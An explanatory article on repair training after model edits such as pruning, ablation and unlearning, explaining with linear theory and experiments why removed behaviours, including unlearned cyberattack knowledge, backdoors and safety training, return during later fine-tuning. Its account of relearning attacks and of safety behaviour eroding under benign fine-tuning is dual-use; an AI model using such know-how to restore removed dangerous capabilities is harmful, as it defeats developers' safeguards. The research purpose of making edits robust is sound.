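# Repair training after model edits, and when it brings removed behaviours back

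## What a repair pass is and what it can restore

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An edit is a deliberate change to those weights after training, made to remove a dangerous capability, an outdated fact or one person's data, or just to make the network smaller. Edits usually also harm things the developer wanted to keep. The usual remedy is a repair pass, which is further training or another weight update that restores the lost performance. Sometimes the repair pass also brings back what the edit removed.

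In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, to mark the names of people, organisations and places in text. Then they ranked its neurons by how distinctively each responded to place names, and set the top half to zero. They measured performance by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's marks that are right with the share of names it finds. Zeroing the neurons lowered the score from 0.937 to 0.034, and retraining for two passes through the training data raised it to 0.915.

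Retraining must also have restored most of the model's ability to recognise place names, although the F1 score covers names of every type. Places make up about 30% of the names in the English test data, so a model that still missed all of them could find at most about 70% of the names. The retrained model found 92%. The ability returned in a different part of the model. The last layer originally had the highest proportion of neurons responsive to places, but after retraining a layer two steps earlier did. The edit had damaged recognition of all names about as much as recognition of places, with F1 falling by 96% across all types and by 94.9% on place names alone.

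### Four kinds of edit

The target of an edit is the behaviour, fact, concept or set of examples that the developer wants to remove. Performance lost on anything else is collateral damage.

Pruning deletes parts of a network, normally by setting weights to zero and holding them there. Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020), in *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, distinguish unstructured pruning, which deletes individual weights anywhere in the network, from structured pruning, which deletes whole neurons, filters or channels. Most pruning aims only to make the model smaller, and a standard rule deletes the weights of lowest magnitude. Pruning for removal instead deletes the parts most active on the target behaviour. Both damage abilities that were meant to be kept, because one neuron often serves several functions and because the remaining weights were trained alongside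 the deleted ones. The damage can be very uneven. When Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, pruned 30% of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, its score on a test of obeying explicit instructions fell from 0.74 to 0.41. Knowledge and reasoning scores held up better, and kept more than half their value even at 50% pruning.

Ablation switches off one component, such as an attention head (a unit that carries information between words), by replacing its output with zero or with an average. A finer version removes a single direction from a layer's activity. That activity on a given word is a vector *h*, and a concept may correspond roughly to one direction *r* of length 1. The edit replaces *h* with *h* − (*h*·*r*)*r*, which leaves nothing along *r*, and a developer can make this permanent by changing the weights that write to *h*. The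 edit does damage because *h*·*r* is rarely zero on unrelated text either, so the model's activity there changes too. The extent of this overlap has to be measured. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found that a few directions accounted for most of the variation in Llama-3.1-8B's activity on the text they wanted it to forget, and they describe those directions as widely shared across samples.

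Fact editing changes a single association, such as the name of a company's chief executive. A common approach treats one weight matrix *W* as a lookup table in which a vector *k* stands for the company and *Wk* is what the layer retrieves. To make the layer retrieve *v* instead, the edit adds a small correction to *W*, giving *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*u*ᵀ/(*u*ᵀ*k*), where *u* is a vector chosen to limit side effects. Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives exactly *v*. But for any other subject, with vector *k*₂, the output shifts by (*v* − *Wk*) times *u*ᵀ*k*₂/*u*ᵀ*k*. Only subjects whose vectors are at right angles to *u* are unaffected, and a large model stores far more subjects than can have vectors at right angles to one another.

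Unlearning aims to remove the influence of a body of data. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) give the standard definitions in *From Dormant to Deleted*. The forget set is the part of the training data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the rest. The ideal result is the model that training from scratch on the retain set alone would produce. Experimenters also use this model, called the retrained reference, as a control. Work on dangerous capabilities uses these terms more loosely. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that the two sets in such work are curated examples of unwanted and wanted abilities, and need not come from the training data.

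The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards to raise the model's error on the forget set. Representation misdirection instead pushes the model's internal activity on forget-set text towards a random vector. Both methods change weights that other abilities also use. When Xiao and colleagues used misdirection to remove knowledge useful for cyberattacks, accuracy on questions about it fell from 57.6% to 28.7%, near the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, also fell, from 65.1% to 52.8%. With the dominant shared directions filtered out of its updates, the same method reached 28.0% on the cyberattack questions and kept MMLU at 64.1%. Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025) observe in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* that even perfect unlearning may reduce performance, since the model has less data to learn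 from. In their image-classification tests, the loss was negligible with up to 30% of the data removed.

### Three kinds of repair

The simplest repair is fine-tuning on retained data. Training continues from the edited weights on examples of what the model should still do, usually with a small learning rate (the size of each adjustment). Some unlearning methods include this step. *MUBox* (2025), a framework for evaluating unlearning, describes an "Impair-Repair" method that first damages the network's ability to recognise one class of images, then trains it on the remaining classes for a few epochs (passes through the data). The training objective in such a repair measures only performance on retained data, so it does not penalise the return of the removed behaviour.

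Distillation trains the edited network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another network, the teacher, which is usually the model as it was before the edit. This is routine in industry. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes it as the way to recover accuracy after pruning, and its base model went through roughly 480 billion tokens (word fragments) of distillation in its two main stages. Mistral made the models in *Ministral 3* (2026) by repeatedly pruning a larger one and distilling from the parent. A pre-edit teacher is ideal for compression but awkward for removal, because it still has the target. In *Learning with Unlearning*, Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026) set the teacher's probability for every deleted class to zero, rescale the others, and query the teacher only on retained images. They acknowledge that the relative probabilities it gives the remaining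 classes still reflect the deleted data. If the deleted images are only part of a class, there is no class to mask. Lee and colleagues avoid these problems by unlearning first, then distilling from the unlearned model into a student with random or partly randomised weights.

Rewinding comes from the pruning literature and has two forms. Weight rewinding resets the surviving weights to their values at an earlier epoch of the original training, then retrains them on the original schedule. Learning-rate rewinding keeps the final weights and replays only the learning-rate schedule. Renda and colleagues found that both gave more accurate pruned networks than fine-tuning did. Weight rewinding makes sense after pruning because the deleted weights stay at zero during retraining. After an edit that only shifts weights, such as gradient ascent, resetting them all would undo the edit and restore a network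 that had already trained on the forget set.

### The recovered fraction

To compare repairs it helps to put capability and target on one scale. The recovered fraction is the share of what the edit took away that the repair gave back:

recovered fraction = (repaired − edited) / (original − edited)

Zero means that the repair changed nothing and 1 means full restoration. In the DistilBERT case the figure for overall F1 is (0.915 − 0.034)/(0.937 − 0.034), or 0.98. The calculation has to be done twice, on a test of general capability and on a test of the target. The numbers in this table are invented, to show how the outcomes differ:

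| Stage (invented figures) | General test | Target test | Capability recovered | Target recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80% | 90% | | |
| After the edit | 60% | 30% | | |
| After repair A | 78% | 33% | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| After repair B | 78% | 84% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| After repair C | 62% | 33% | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Repair A restores only capability, B restores both capability and the removed behaviour, and C restores almost nothing. The model scores 78% on the general test after either A or B, so a developer who looked only at that test could not tell them apart.

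All three happen in practice. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) is an early example of capability returning alone. It studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a network and triggers with a special input. In a speech recogniser, the backdoor worked 77% of the time. Pruning neurons that stayed inactive on ordinary speech cut this to 13% but lowered ordinary accuracy by about 4 points. In the version that added fine-tuning on clean recordings, the backdoor worked 2% of the time and accuracy was 98.8%, against 99.0% originally. If we treat the two results as successive stages, the recovered fraction is about 0.95 for capability and −0.17 for the target, meaning that the repair weakened the backdoor further. At the other extreme, Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers on the retain set alone, and accuracy on the forgotten images rose from around 50% to nearly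 100%, while the retrained reference stayed at 50%.

Repair can also fail to restore capabilities fully. *PASER* (2025), which presents a method for choosing repair data, warns that some capabilities improve little after pruning, whatever the quality or quantity of the data, because the structures that computed them are gone. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that one public model, which lost half its layers and was then distilled on about 94 billion tokens, still scored only 23.9% on a set of school mathematics problems, or 49.2% of its original score. The 49.2% measures retention, and calculating the recovered fraction would also require the score straight after pruning.

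This measure can mislead in three ways. If the edit barely changed a score, the denominator is close to zero and the fraction means little. A target score can also fall because the edit damaged the model's ability to answer questions, even though the knowledge remains. Salim and colleagues argue that much of the loss on their mathematics test after pruning was a failure to respond coherently to the prompt, and that the knowledge was probably still there. In such cases, the score will rise again once repair restores the ability to answer, although the edit never removed the knowledge. Finally, some of the rise may come from general skill, since a model that never saw the forget set can still get part of it right. Some measures therefore subtract the retrained reference's score.

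### Reversion and re-encoding

Target return is a rise in the target during or after a repair pass. It can happen in two ways. In reversion, the weights move back towards their pre-edit values and the old behaviour resumes. In re-encoding, the network relearns the target from information in the repair data, possibly in different weights.

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, observed reversion in networks small enough to interpret directly. They trained two-layer networks to detect whether an input satisfied any of several logical clauses, each representing a concept. They then erased one clause by subtracting from the weights the change that extra training on it would have produced, and fine-tuned on the other clauses only. In 83% of runs, the network was again detecting at least 80% of the erased clause's examples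 within 60 epochs, though it had seen none of them since the edit. They split each weight change during fine-tuning into a part along the line of the original edit and a part at right angles to it. The share along the line averaged between 0.96 and 1.00. A random move would average about 0.42 for a clause of four variables, so random drift is a poor explanation. The measure doesn't distinguish moving back toward the original weights from moving further away, but the clause's return in most runs suggests that the weights moved back. When they instead erased the clause by training a student on data without it, which left weights almost unrelated to the original ones, fine-tuning on other clauses never brought it back. These are toy networks, and the results don't establish whether large models behave as cleanly.

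DistilBERT seems to have re-encoded place names. Lo and colleagues retrained it on the same kind of labelled text as before, which contained thousands of place names, and neurons that had not represented places began to represent them. One neuron that originally responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" was responding to "Damascus" two epochs later.

If the repair data contain the target and it returns, the network may have relearned it from those data or recovered it from what the edit left in the weights, and we cannot tell which from the scores alone. If the data do not contain the target, the network has nothing to relearn it from, so a return is evidence that the edit left it recoverable in the weights. The literature calls this second case benign relearning, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) formally requires that the fine-tuning data and the target examples share no members.

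That condition is weaker than it sounds, because data can carry information about the target without including it. Jasiorski and colleagues' "healing" method deliberately retrains a model on examples similar to the deleted ones, and they report that this brings back some properties of the deleted examples. A pre-edit teacher can similarly pass on information about the target through its probabilities.

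Re-encoding and reversion also have different remedies. A developer can counter re-encoding by filtering the repair data or changing the teacher. Filtering does nothing against reversion, because the information is already in the weights, so the developer has to change the edit itself. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the unlearned models whose weights had moved furthest from the original were the most resistant to the removed behaviour returning.

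## Theory: why training on one thing can restore another

An explanation for reversion comes from research on small networks as models of memory, in which relearning some forgotten associations brings back others.

In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) trained a network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs on 100 pairs of random binary strings. Because the pairs were random, knowing some did not help in guessing the rest. After the network had learned them all, they trained it on five new pairs, which damaged its memory of the old ones. When they then retrained it on 50 of the original pairs, performance on the other 50 at first improved almost as fast as on the retrained ones. The same happened when they retrained on only 10 pairs and tested the other 90.

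The network stores each association across many connections, which it also uses for many other associations. Learning the five new pairs pushed the weights away from values that suited all 100 old pairs. Retraining on any of the old pairs pushes the weights back towards those values, so performance on the other old pairs improves too.

Hinton and Plaut calculated the effect for a network without hidden units, whose output is the sum of its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose random noise has disturbed the weights. A small correction for input *a* changes the output for input *b* in proportion to their dot product *a*·*b* (multiply matching entries and add up). The expected benefit to *b*, as a fraction of the benefit from training on *b* directly, is (*a*·*b*)²/(*b*·*b*)². For random strings of *n* zeros and ones, *a*·*b* is about *n*/4 and *b*·*b* about *n*/2, so this fraction is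 about 1/4. If one unit is the benefit from direct training and 50 of 100 associations are retrained, each untrained association gains 50 × 1/4 = 12.5 units. Each retrained one gains 1 unit from its own training and 49 × 1/4 from the rest, or 13.25 in total. The untrained associations therefore improve 94% as fast as the retrained ones at first, and simulations of such networks agreed well with this figure. The transfer weakens as retraining goes on, and there is none if the inputs are orthogonal (*a*·*b* = 0).

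### Training on unrelated material

Harvey and Stone (1995) argued in *Unicycling Helps Your French* that learning new material can revive old associations, even if the two are unrelated. They treat each possible setting of the weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. After learning its original task, the network is at point *A*. Forgetting moves it to a point *B*, at distance *r* from *A*. Training on a new task then moves it from *B* towards a third point, *C*, at distance *d* from *A*. If the path from *B* to *C* initially approaches *A*, performance on the original task should improve at first.

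Let *u* be the direction from *A* to *B* and *c* the direction from *A* to *C*, both of length 1. The path at first moves closer to *A* whenever *u*·*c* is less than *r*/*d*. In a space of *n* dimensions, the dot product of two random directions is typically around 1/√*n* in size, or about 0.03 with 1,000 weights. So even if *C* is five times as far from *A* as *B* is, and *r*/*d* is therefore 0.2, a randomly placed *B* will almost always meet the condition.

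The same geometry implies that the benefit is small and brief. If *u* and *c* are at right angles, the path comes closest to *A* after covering *r*²/(*r*² + *d*²) of its length. For *d* = 5*r*, this point is 4% of the way along, where the distance to *A* has shrunk by only 2%. At 8%, the network is as far from *A* as when it started, and after that it is farther away.

Harvey and Stone tested the idea on a network the same size as Hinton and Plaut's, again with 100 random pairs as the original task. In one experiment they caused forgetting by training on five new pairs, then trained on another five and tracked performance on the original task. It improved after one epoch in 241 of 380 runs (63%), but after the fifth epoch the share fell below half. In a second experiment they caused forgetting by adding random noise of similar size to the weights. Performance improved after one epoch in 248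 of 380 runs (65%), and the share stayed above half for all 50 epochs.

Both figures are well short of the near-certainty that the geometry predicts. Harvey and Stone attribute this to their simplifying assumptions. Training rarely moves the weights in a straight line, and many points may solve the new task, so training can move the weights toward a nearby one. When earlier training causes the forgetting, *B* is also not a random point on the sphere around *A*, which may be why the effect faded sooner in the first experiment. Harvey and Stone reported how many runs improved, but not by how much. The first 380 runs also reused one original task and 20 sets of new pairs, so they are not independent trials. For a developer, the result means that the target can rise slightly early in repair training even when the repair data are unrelated to it, but a large or lasting return needs a more specific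 cause.

### How much returns after random forgetting

Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, worked out how much comes back when relearning runs to completion. They considered a linear network with *n* weights and one output, *w*·*x*, where *w* is the list of weights and *x* the input. It learns two sets of associations perfectly, *n*₁ in one and *n*₂ in the other, with *n*₁ + *n*₂ no greater than *n*. The inputs are random, with every direction equally likely. After forgetting, the network relearns only the second set. The derivation has five steps:

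1. Forgetting adds a random vector *v* to the learned weights *w*₀. The error on an input *x* from the first set is then *x*·*v*. On average its square is *s*|*v*|², where |*v*| is the length of *v* and *s* depends only on the size of the inputs.
2. Relearning corrects the weights by adding multiples of the relearned inputs. The weights can therefore move only within the span of those inputs, meaning all the vectors that weighted sums of them can produce. The span has *n*₂ dimensions.
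3. Relearning ends when the *n*₂ outputs are right again, which happens when it has removed all of *v* that lies in the span. Call that part *Pv*, the projection of *v* onto the span. What remains of the disturbance is *v* − *Pv*.
4. The average squared error on the first set is now *s*|*v* − *Pv*|². Because *Pv* and *v* − *Pv* are at right angles, this equals *s*(|*v*|² − |*Pv*|²). Relearning has removed a share |*Pv*|²/|*v*|² of the error.
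5. A random *v* has, on average, an equal part of its squared length along each of *n* perpendicular directions, and *n*₂ of these make up the span. The expected share is therefore *n*₂/*n*.

With *n* = 100 and *n*₂ = 50, relearning half the associations removes half the expected error on the other half. Stone and Jupp's simulations gave a mean of about 0.5 over 1,000 runs. A network with two weights and one relearned association has the same mean, but its results vary much more. The untrained association improves in only 68% of cases. For the larger network, their formula gives a probability of improvement of at least about 90%. This probability approaches 1 as networks grow, if both sets of associations grow in proportion.

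The effect is weaker in networks with spare weights. If a network relearns 90 associations and has 100 weights, the expected share is 0.90. With 1,000 weights it is 0.09, because the random disturbance is spread over 1,000 directions and relearning still corrects only 90 of them. Stone and Jupp conclude that pruning unused connections strengthens the recovery. If the same holds for modern networks, a removed behaviour may return more readily in a compact network than in one with spare capacity.

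None of this requires the two sets to resemble each other. The effect is recovery, which depends on the original learning, rather than generalisation, which does not. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* also draws this distinction. Stone and Jupp proved that learning *n*₂ new associations produces, on average, no more recovery than relearning *n*₂ old ones.

### When relearning makes the rest worse

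The recovery depends on how the network forgot. *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008) used the same linear network but replaced random noise with decay, which multiplies every weight by a factor *r* below 1. With decay, relearning one set increased the expected error on the other.

For an association that the network does not relearn, with input *x* and correct output *y*, decay reduces the output from *y* to *ry*, so the error is (1 − *r*)*y*. The weights have lost (1 − *r*)*w*₀, and relearning restores the part of this that lies in the span of the relearned inputs, (1 − *r*)*Pw*₀. That changes the output on *x* by (1 − *r*)(*x*·*Pw*₀). But *Pw*₀ depends only on the relearned associations, which carry no information about *y*. The change is therefore as likely to increase the error as to reduce it, and adding an unrelated random amount to an error increases its average square.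 After random noise, by contrast, the error and the correction both come from the same vector *v*, so they tend to cancel.

Stone and Jupp simulated this with 100 weights and two sets of 50 associations. Their formula predicts that relearning one set will add (1 − *r*)² to the average squared error of each association in the other, doubling the error caused by the decay. For example, if every weight shrinks by 20%, the error starts at 0.04 and relearning raises it to about 0.08.

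In this case the weights still move closer to their original values, because relearning restores part of what they lost. Moving towards the original weights therefore does not guarantee that every old behaviour improves. A developer has to know which parts of the change the repair reverses and how those parts affect the target.

### The same algebra for a deliberate edit

Edits that remove a behaviour usually move the weights in a direction chosen for its effect on that behaviour, unlike random noise or uniform decay. The following calculation illustrates what repair does to such an edit in a linear network.

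Let *t* be the target input, scaled to length 1, and suppose the edit must lower the output on *t* by *a*. The most direct way is to subtract *a* times *t* from the weights, which moves them in the same direction as gradient ascent would. This lowers the output on *t* by *a*(*t*·*t*) = *a*. It also lowers the output on a retained input *x* by *a*(*x*·*t*), which is the collateral damage.

Full repair means training on the retained inputs until all their outputs are back to their original values. As in Stone and Jupp's derivation, this restores exactly the part of the edit that lies in the span of the retained inputs, *aPt*. The weights end at *w*₀ − *a*(*t* − *Pt*). The output on the target is now below its original value by

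*a* *t*·(*t* − *Pt*) = *a*(1 − |*Pt*|²).

If θ is the angle between *t* and the span, then |*Pt*| = cos θ. The remaining reduction is *a*(1 − cos²θ), so repair reverses a fraction cos²θ of the loss in the target and all of the loss in capability.

A network with two weights is enough to check this. Let the only retained input be (1, 0) and the target (0.6, 0.8), so that cos θ = 0.6. With *a* = 1, the edit subtracts 0.6 from the first weight and 0.8 from the second. The retained output falls by 0.6 and the target output by 1. Repair adds 0.6 back to the first weight and leaves the second alone, because the retained input has a zero there. This raises the target output by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Other angles give:

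| cos θ | Fall in the retained output after the edit | Share of the edit that full repair undoes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Here, overlap between the target and the retained inputs causes both the collateral damage from an edit and the return of the target behaviour during repair. The edits that most need repair are therefore also the ones that repair undoes most completely.

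A developer can avoid both by editing along *t* − *Pt*, the part of the target that is orthogonal to the span. Every retained input has a dot product of zero with this direction, so no retained output changes. Training on the retained data therefore has no error to correct and leaves the weights unchanged. In the fact-editing formula, choosing *u* orthogonal to the vectors of other subjects serves the same purpose. The edit must be larger, however. To lower the target output by *a*, the weights must move a distance *a*/sin θ, which is 1.25*a* when cos θ is 0.6 and 2.3*a* when it is 0.9. When cos θ is 1, no such edit exists, because the retained outputs fully determine the target output. The protection also covers only the span the developer calculated, so later training on inputs outside it can still move the weights back.

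The choice of repair examples also matters, because the examples determine the span. Plaut (1992), in *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, modelled rehabilitation after brain injury by retraining a damaged network that linked written words to their meanings. How much the network relearned, and how much it improved on words left out of the retraining, varied considerably with the location of the damage. In a second simulation, retraining on words with meanings unusual for their category improved the untreated words more than retraining on typical words did. One possible reason is that unusual examples together cover more directions, although the projection argument is exact only for linear networks. If so, a developer who chooses varied repair data to restore as much capability as possible may also restore more of the target.

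If pruning deletes nonzero weights and they stay at zero, the network cannot return to its original weights, but the removed behaviour can still return through the weights that remain. Suppose a linear network has two weights, both equal to 1, with a retained input (1, 1) and a target input (1, 2). The outputs are 2 and 3. Deleting the second weight reduces both outputs to 1. Repair training on the retained input alone then raises the first weight to 2, which fully restores the retained output and raises the target output to 2, recovering half of what the target lost.

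### Tangent kernels in language models

A small enough change to a large network's weights alters its outputs almost linearly, even though the network itself is not linear. Each example has a gradient, a list of how much the output would change per unit change in each weight. A training step on one example changes the output on another in proportion to the dot product of their gradients, which is called the tangent kernel. In a linear network the gradient is the input, so the kernel is the same *a*·*b* that Hinton and Plaut used. The cos²θ result also holds for large networks, with gradients in place of inputs, as long as the gradients stay roughly constant throughout the edit and the repair.

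Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use the kernel to explain why fine-tuned behaviours are easy to reverse. They sort a model's possible responses into two classes, such as safe and unsafe, and calculate how each training step changes the probability of the first class. To apply this to unlearning, they put responses that express the target knowledge in the second class and all others in the first. A fall in the probability of the first class then counts as target return.

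The simplest version has responses of one token, and a kernel under which training on a token directly affects only that token's score. Let *q* be the probability of a response free of the target knowledge. Let *f* and *k* be the distributions of tokens within the knowledge-free and knowledge-bearing classes, and *d* the distribution in the training data. Each step changes *q* in proportion to

*q*(1 − *q*) × [(*f* − *k*)·*d* − *q*(*f*·*f*) + (1 − *q*)(*k*·*k*)].

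Huang and colleagues call the term containing *d* the driving force and the other two terms together the rebound force. The quantity *f*·*f* measures how concentrated the knowledge-free responses are. It is 1 if the model always gives the same response and 1/10 if it gives ten responses equally often.

Suppose that unlearning has raised *q* to 0.9, and that the knowledge-bearing responses are spread evenly over ten tokens. If the model always avoids the subject with one stock reply, the rebound force is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If it spreads its avoidances evenly over ten replies, the force is −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08. The pull back towards the target is about eleven times as strong with one stock reply as with ten.

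The rebound force, however, depends on the model's current responses and the kernel, and contains no separate record of the original weights, so its name can mislead. If the training data match the model's current responses exactly, the driving force cancels the rebound force and nothing changes. Earlier training still has an effect through *k*, because unlearning may make responses that contain the knowledge rare without changing their content. Text on a related topic may have gradients that align with those responses, so training on it can make them more likely. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may explain benign relearning.

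To test the effect of narrowness, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to respond safely to harmful requests, using four datasets that ranged from a single fixed refusal to responses in ten different styles. Then they fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. The models started this stage equally safe, but those trained on narrower refusals lost their safety faster. This resembles a repair pass because the later data was not meant to reverse the earlier training.

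In a second set of experiments, Huang and colleagues tested whether a behaviour leaves traces after training has reversed it. They trained models on a behaviour, trained them in the opposite direction until their test scores were back near the baseline, and then taught them the original behaviour again. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models relearned. One Gemma model that had skipped the first round gave the safe responses from that round an average log-probability of −1.376 per token, equivalent to a probability of about 0.25. For a model that had gone through 1,024 steps of first-round training and then the reversal, the figure was −1.041, or about 0.35. The two models had similar safety scores, but the second had kept a trace of its first-round training. Huang and colleagues compare this trace to the part of an old solution that later training in a linear network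 leaves unchanged because it is orthogonal to the new data.

Huang and colleagues' theory assumes that the relative sizes of the kernel's entries stay fairly stable during fine-tuning. Earlier work supports this for limited fine-tuning of whole models, but they say it is unclear whether it holds at industrial scale. They could not measure the two forces directly in language models, so the experiments test only whether the overall pattern fits the theory. The account of unlearning also doesn't cover methods that act on internal activity, such as representation misdirection, and it applies only to knowledge that the model acquired in fine-tuning. Models usually pick up dangerous knowledge in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, so the account leaves out many of the cases that matter most for safety.

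### Dominant and minor components

The cos²θ formula assumes that repair runs until it has corrected every retained output. Real repairs stop sooner, so the speed of correction in each direction also matters. Xiao and colleagues measured this for relearning in Llama-3.1-8B. They split the model's internal activity on the forget set into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activity varies along them. Gradient ascent mostly changed the components with the most variation. Fine-tuning to recover the knowledge then often reversed more than 90% of that change, and considerably less of the change along the minor components.

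They derive an approximate formula for the share of the change that relearning reverses along a component:

recovery = 1 − exp(−*c*σ²*T*)

Here σ² is the variance of activity along the component, *T* is the number of training steps and *c* is a constant. When *c*σ²*T* reaches 3 for a dominant component, relearning has reversed 95% of the change along it. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, *c*σ²*T* is 0.03 after the same number of steps, and relearning has reversed only 3% of the change. Reaching 95% for that component would take a hundred times as many steps.

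The same exponential describes gradual repair in the earlier linear network, with σ² now standing for the variance of the retained inputs. Repair reverses the edit at a different speed along each component *v*ₖ, and the total share it undoes is the sum of (*t*·*v*ₖ)²(1 − exp(−*c*σₖ²*T*)) over all components. With unlimited training, every component with any variance recovers fully and the sum becomes cos²θ.

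Stopping repair early can therefore recover most of the lost capability without restoring all of the target. Suppose an edit lies wholly within the retained span, so that full repair would undo all of it. Suppose also that half of its squared length lies along a component with variance 1 and half along one with variance 0.01. When *cT* = 3, repair has undone 49% of the edit but has removed almost 99% of the squared error on the retained inputs. Further training would recover little more capability and would eventually restore the rest of the target.

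Xiao and colleagues add that even long training may never recover the minor components of a language model. They argue that corrections from different examples reinforce one another in the dominant components, because these carry features common to many texts, but average out in the minor components, which carry details specific to each example.

The formula makes the strong assumptions that the network is linear near its original weights and that the kernel is roughly the same for every pair of examples, which is exact only for infinitely wide networks. The second assumption fits poorly with Huang and colleagues' explanation of benign relearning, in which related text matters because its kernel with the target is larger. The formula also assumes that the relearning data have the same dominant components as the forget set. This is reasonable for Xiao and colleagues' main test, which fine-tunes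 on 80% of the forget set and measures recovery on the other 20%. The retained data used in a repair pass may have different dominant components, in which case the formula would overstate how quickly the target returns.

They also tested the idea by intervention. They took an unlearning method that already filtered shared directions out of its updates and removed 32 more directions from its training objective, choosing either the dominant ones, a middle group or a random set. After unlearning, accuracy on the cyberattack questions was 25.9%, 19.6% and 19.9% respectively, and relearning raised it to 31.6%, 36.9% and 37.6%. The rise was 5.7 points in the first case and more than 17 in the others, partly because the middle and random versions started below the 25% expected from guessing. The final scores were 6.6, 11.9 and 12.6 points above 25%, so removing the dominant directions roughly halved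 the recovered knowledge. The advantage was smaller on biology questions, where accuracy after relearning was 26.4%, against 29.3% and 29.7%. Removing dominant directions hardly helped plain representation misdirection, which lacks the filter. Its accuracy on the cyberattack questions still returned to 53.9%, compared with 54.6% for the unmodified method.

All these linear accounts are least reliable for large edits. Deleting half the neurons in a layer, or running gradient ascent until the model breaks down, can change the gradients themselves, in which case a kernel calculated before the edit no longer predicts the effect of repair. Hidden layers can also weaken the overlap that the effect depends on. Hinton and Plaut noted that, with enough training, networks tend to represent unrelated items with different sets of units. Repairing one item would then have little effect on another, even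 if the two overlapped early in training.

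## Experiments that prune a network and retrain it

The linear theory is least reliable for large edits, such as deleting half the neurons in a network. Experiments can show directly what retraining brings back if they score the target behaviour separately from general capability before pruning, after pruning and after retraining, but few experiments do this.

### Following a pruned concept

In the DistilBERT experiment, Lo and colleagues identified the place neurons using a separate body of text in which each word is labelled by meaning. They averaged each neuron's activity over the place words and over all other words, and ranked the neurons by the size of the difference between the two averages. They then deleted the top half and retrained the model on the labelled news text it had first learned the task from.

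The F1 score for all names recovered to 0.915 after two epochs and reached 0.928 after eight. In one run, the score for place names alone fell from 0.959 to 0.049 and returned to 0.941 after two epochs. The recovered fraction is 0.98, the same as for all names, so retraining restored the target as fully as it restored general capability. Pruning the neurons for people's names gave a similar result, with F1 on those names falling from 0.965 to 0.020 and returning to 0.947.

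Lo and colleagues defined two measures to find out where the concept had gone. The first, concept saliency, is a neuron's position in the ranking, scaled so that the top 100 neurons score 1. Among neurons scoring above 0.5, the share in the last layer fell from 22% to 9%, while the share in layer 4, two layers earlier, rose from 14% to 20%. In GPT-2, which has more layers, the concept spread fairly evenly across them.

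Saliency can show where a concept is but not how much of it is present, because some neurons always rank first. Pruning alone may also raise the scores. If the new ranking still includes the pruned neurons, which no longer respond to anything, they drop to the bottom and the surviving neurons fill the top half. The survivors would then average about 0.75 even if they had learned nothing.

The words that activate a neuron most strongly are better evidence. One neuron's top five words were originally surnames, including "Wilcox" and "Navarro". After two epochs of retraining, they were "Straits", "Town", "Congo", "Delhi" and "Hague".

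Even in DistilBERT, the concept moved only partly to earlier layers. It spread towards the middle of the network, but the neurons with the highest saliency after retraining were still in the later layers. The evidence of a move is less reliable for DistilGPT2, a small text-generating model. Its last layer held 26% of the salient neurons in one experiment and 7% in a companion experiment, although both figures describe the model before any pruning.

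The second measure, concept similarity, compares a neuron's top five words before pruning and after retraining. Lo and colleagues converted the words to vectors with Word2Vec, which gives similar vectors to words used in similar contexts. They averaged each set of five and took the cosine of the angle between the two averages, treating anything above 0.5 as a meaningful relationship. In DistilBERT, the neurons that responded most distinctively to places after retraining tended to have represented something similar before pruning. Lo and colleagues suggest that this had primed them to take on the lost concept. They also found neurons that combined old and new meanings. For example, after eight epochs, the neuron that had come to respond to "Damascus" had both "Maltese" and its original "Bronze" among its top five words.

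The link between similarity and relearning is weak, and Lo and colleagues warn against drawing definite conclusions from it. In DistilGPT2, most neurons scored above 0.5 on similarity whether or not they had come to represent place names. After Lo and colleagues pruned people's names from DistilBERT and retrained it, average similarity was only 0.11 in layer 5 and 0.04 in layer 6, the two layers with the highest saliency for those names.

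### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment shows re-encoding from text full of place names, but it doesn't show whether the concept would return from text without them. The pruned network's recovery within two epochs doesn't answer this question. The unpruned model had needed only three epochs to learn the task, so the quick recovery isn't evidence that the pruned network had retained anything about places. A direct test would retrain the same pruned model on sentences without place names, then score it on places.

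Lo and colleagues also do not state whether they held the deleted weights at zero during retraining. If they did not, retraining could have restored some of the pruned neurons in place. Their diagrams of the retrained network mark the pruned neurons as inactive, and their layer counts leave them out, which suggests that retraining did not restore them.

This matters because a network may rebuild a mechanism in its old place if the weights there are free to change. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes a model damaged by training on corrupted data, which leaves every weight free to change. After three epochs of training on the original data, the attention heads that had stopped performing the task were performing it again. The difference from the DistilBERT result may come from the pruning, but the two experiments used different models and tasks.

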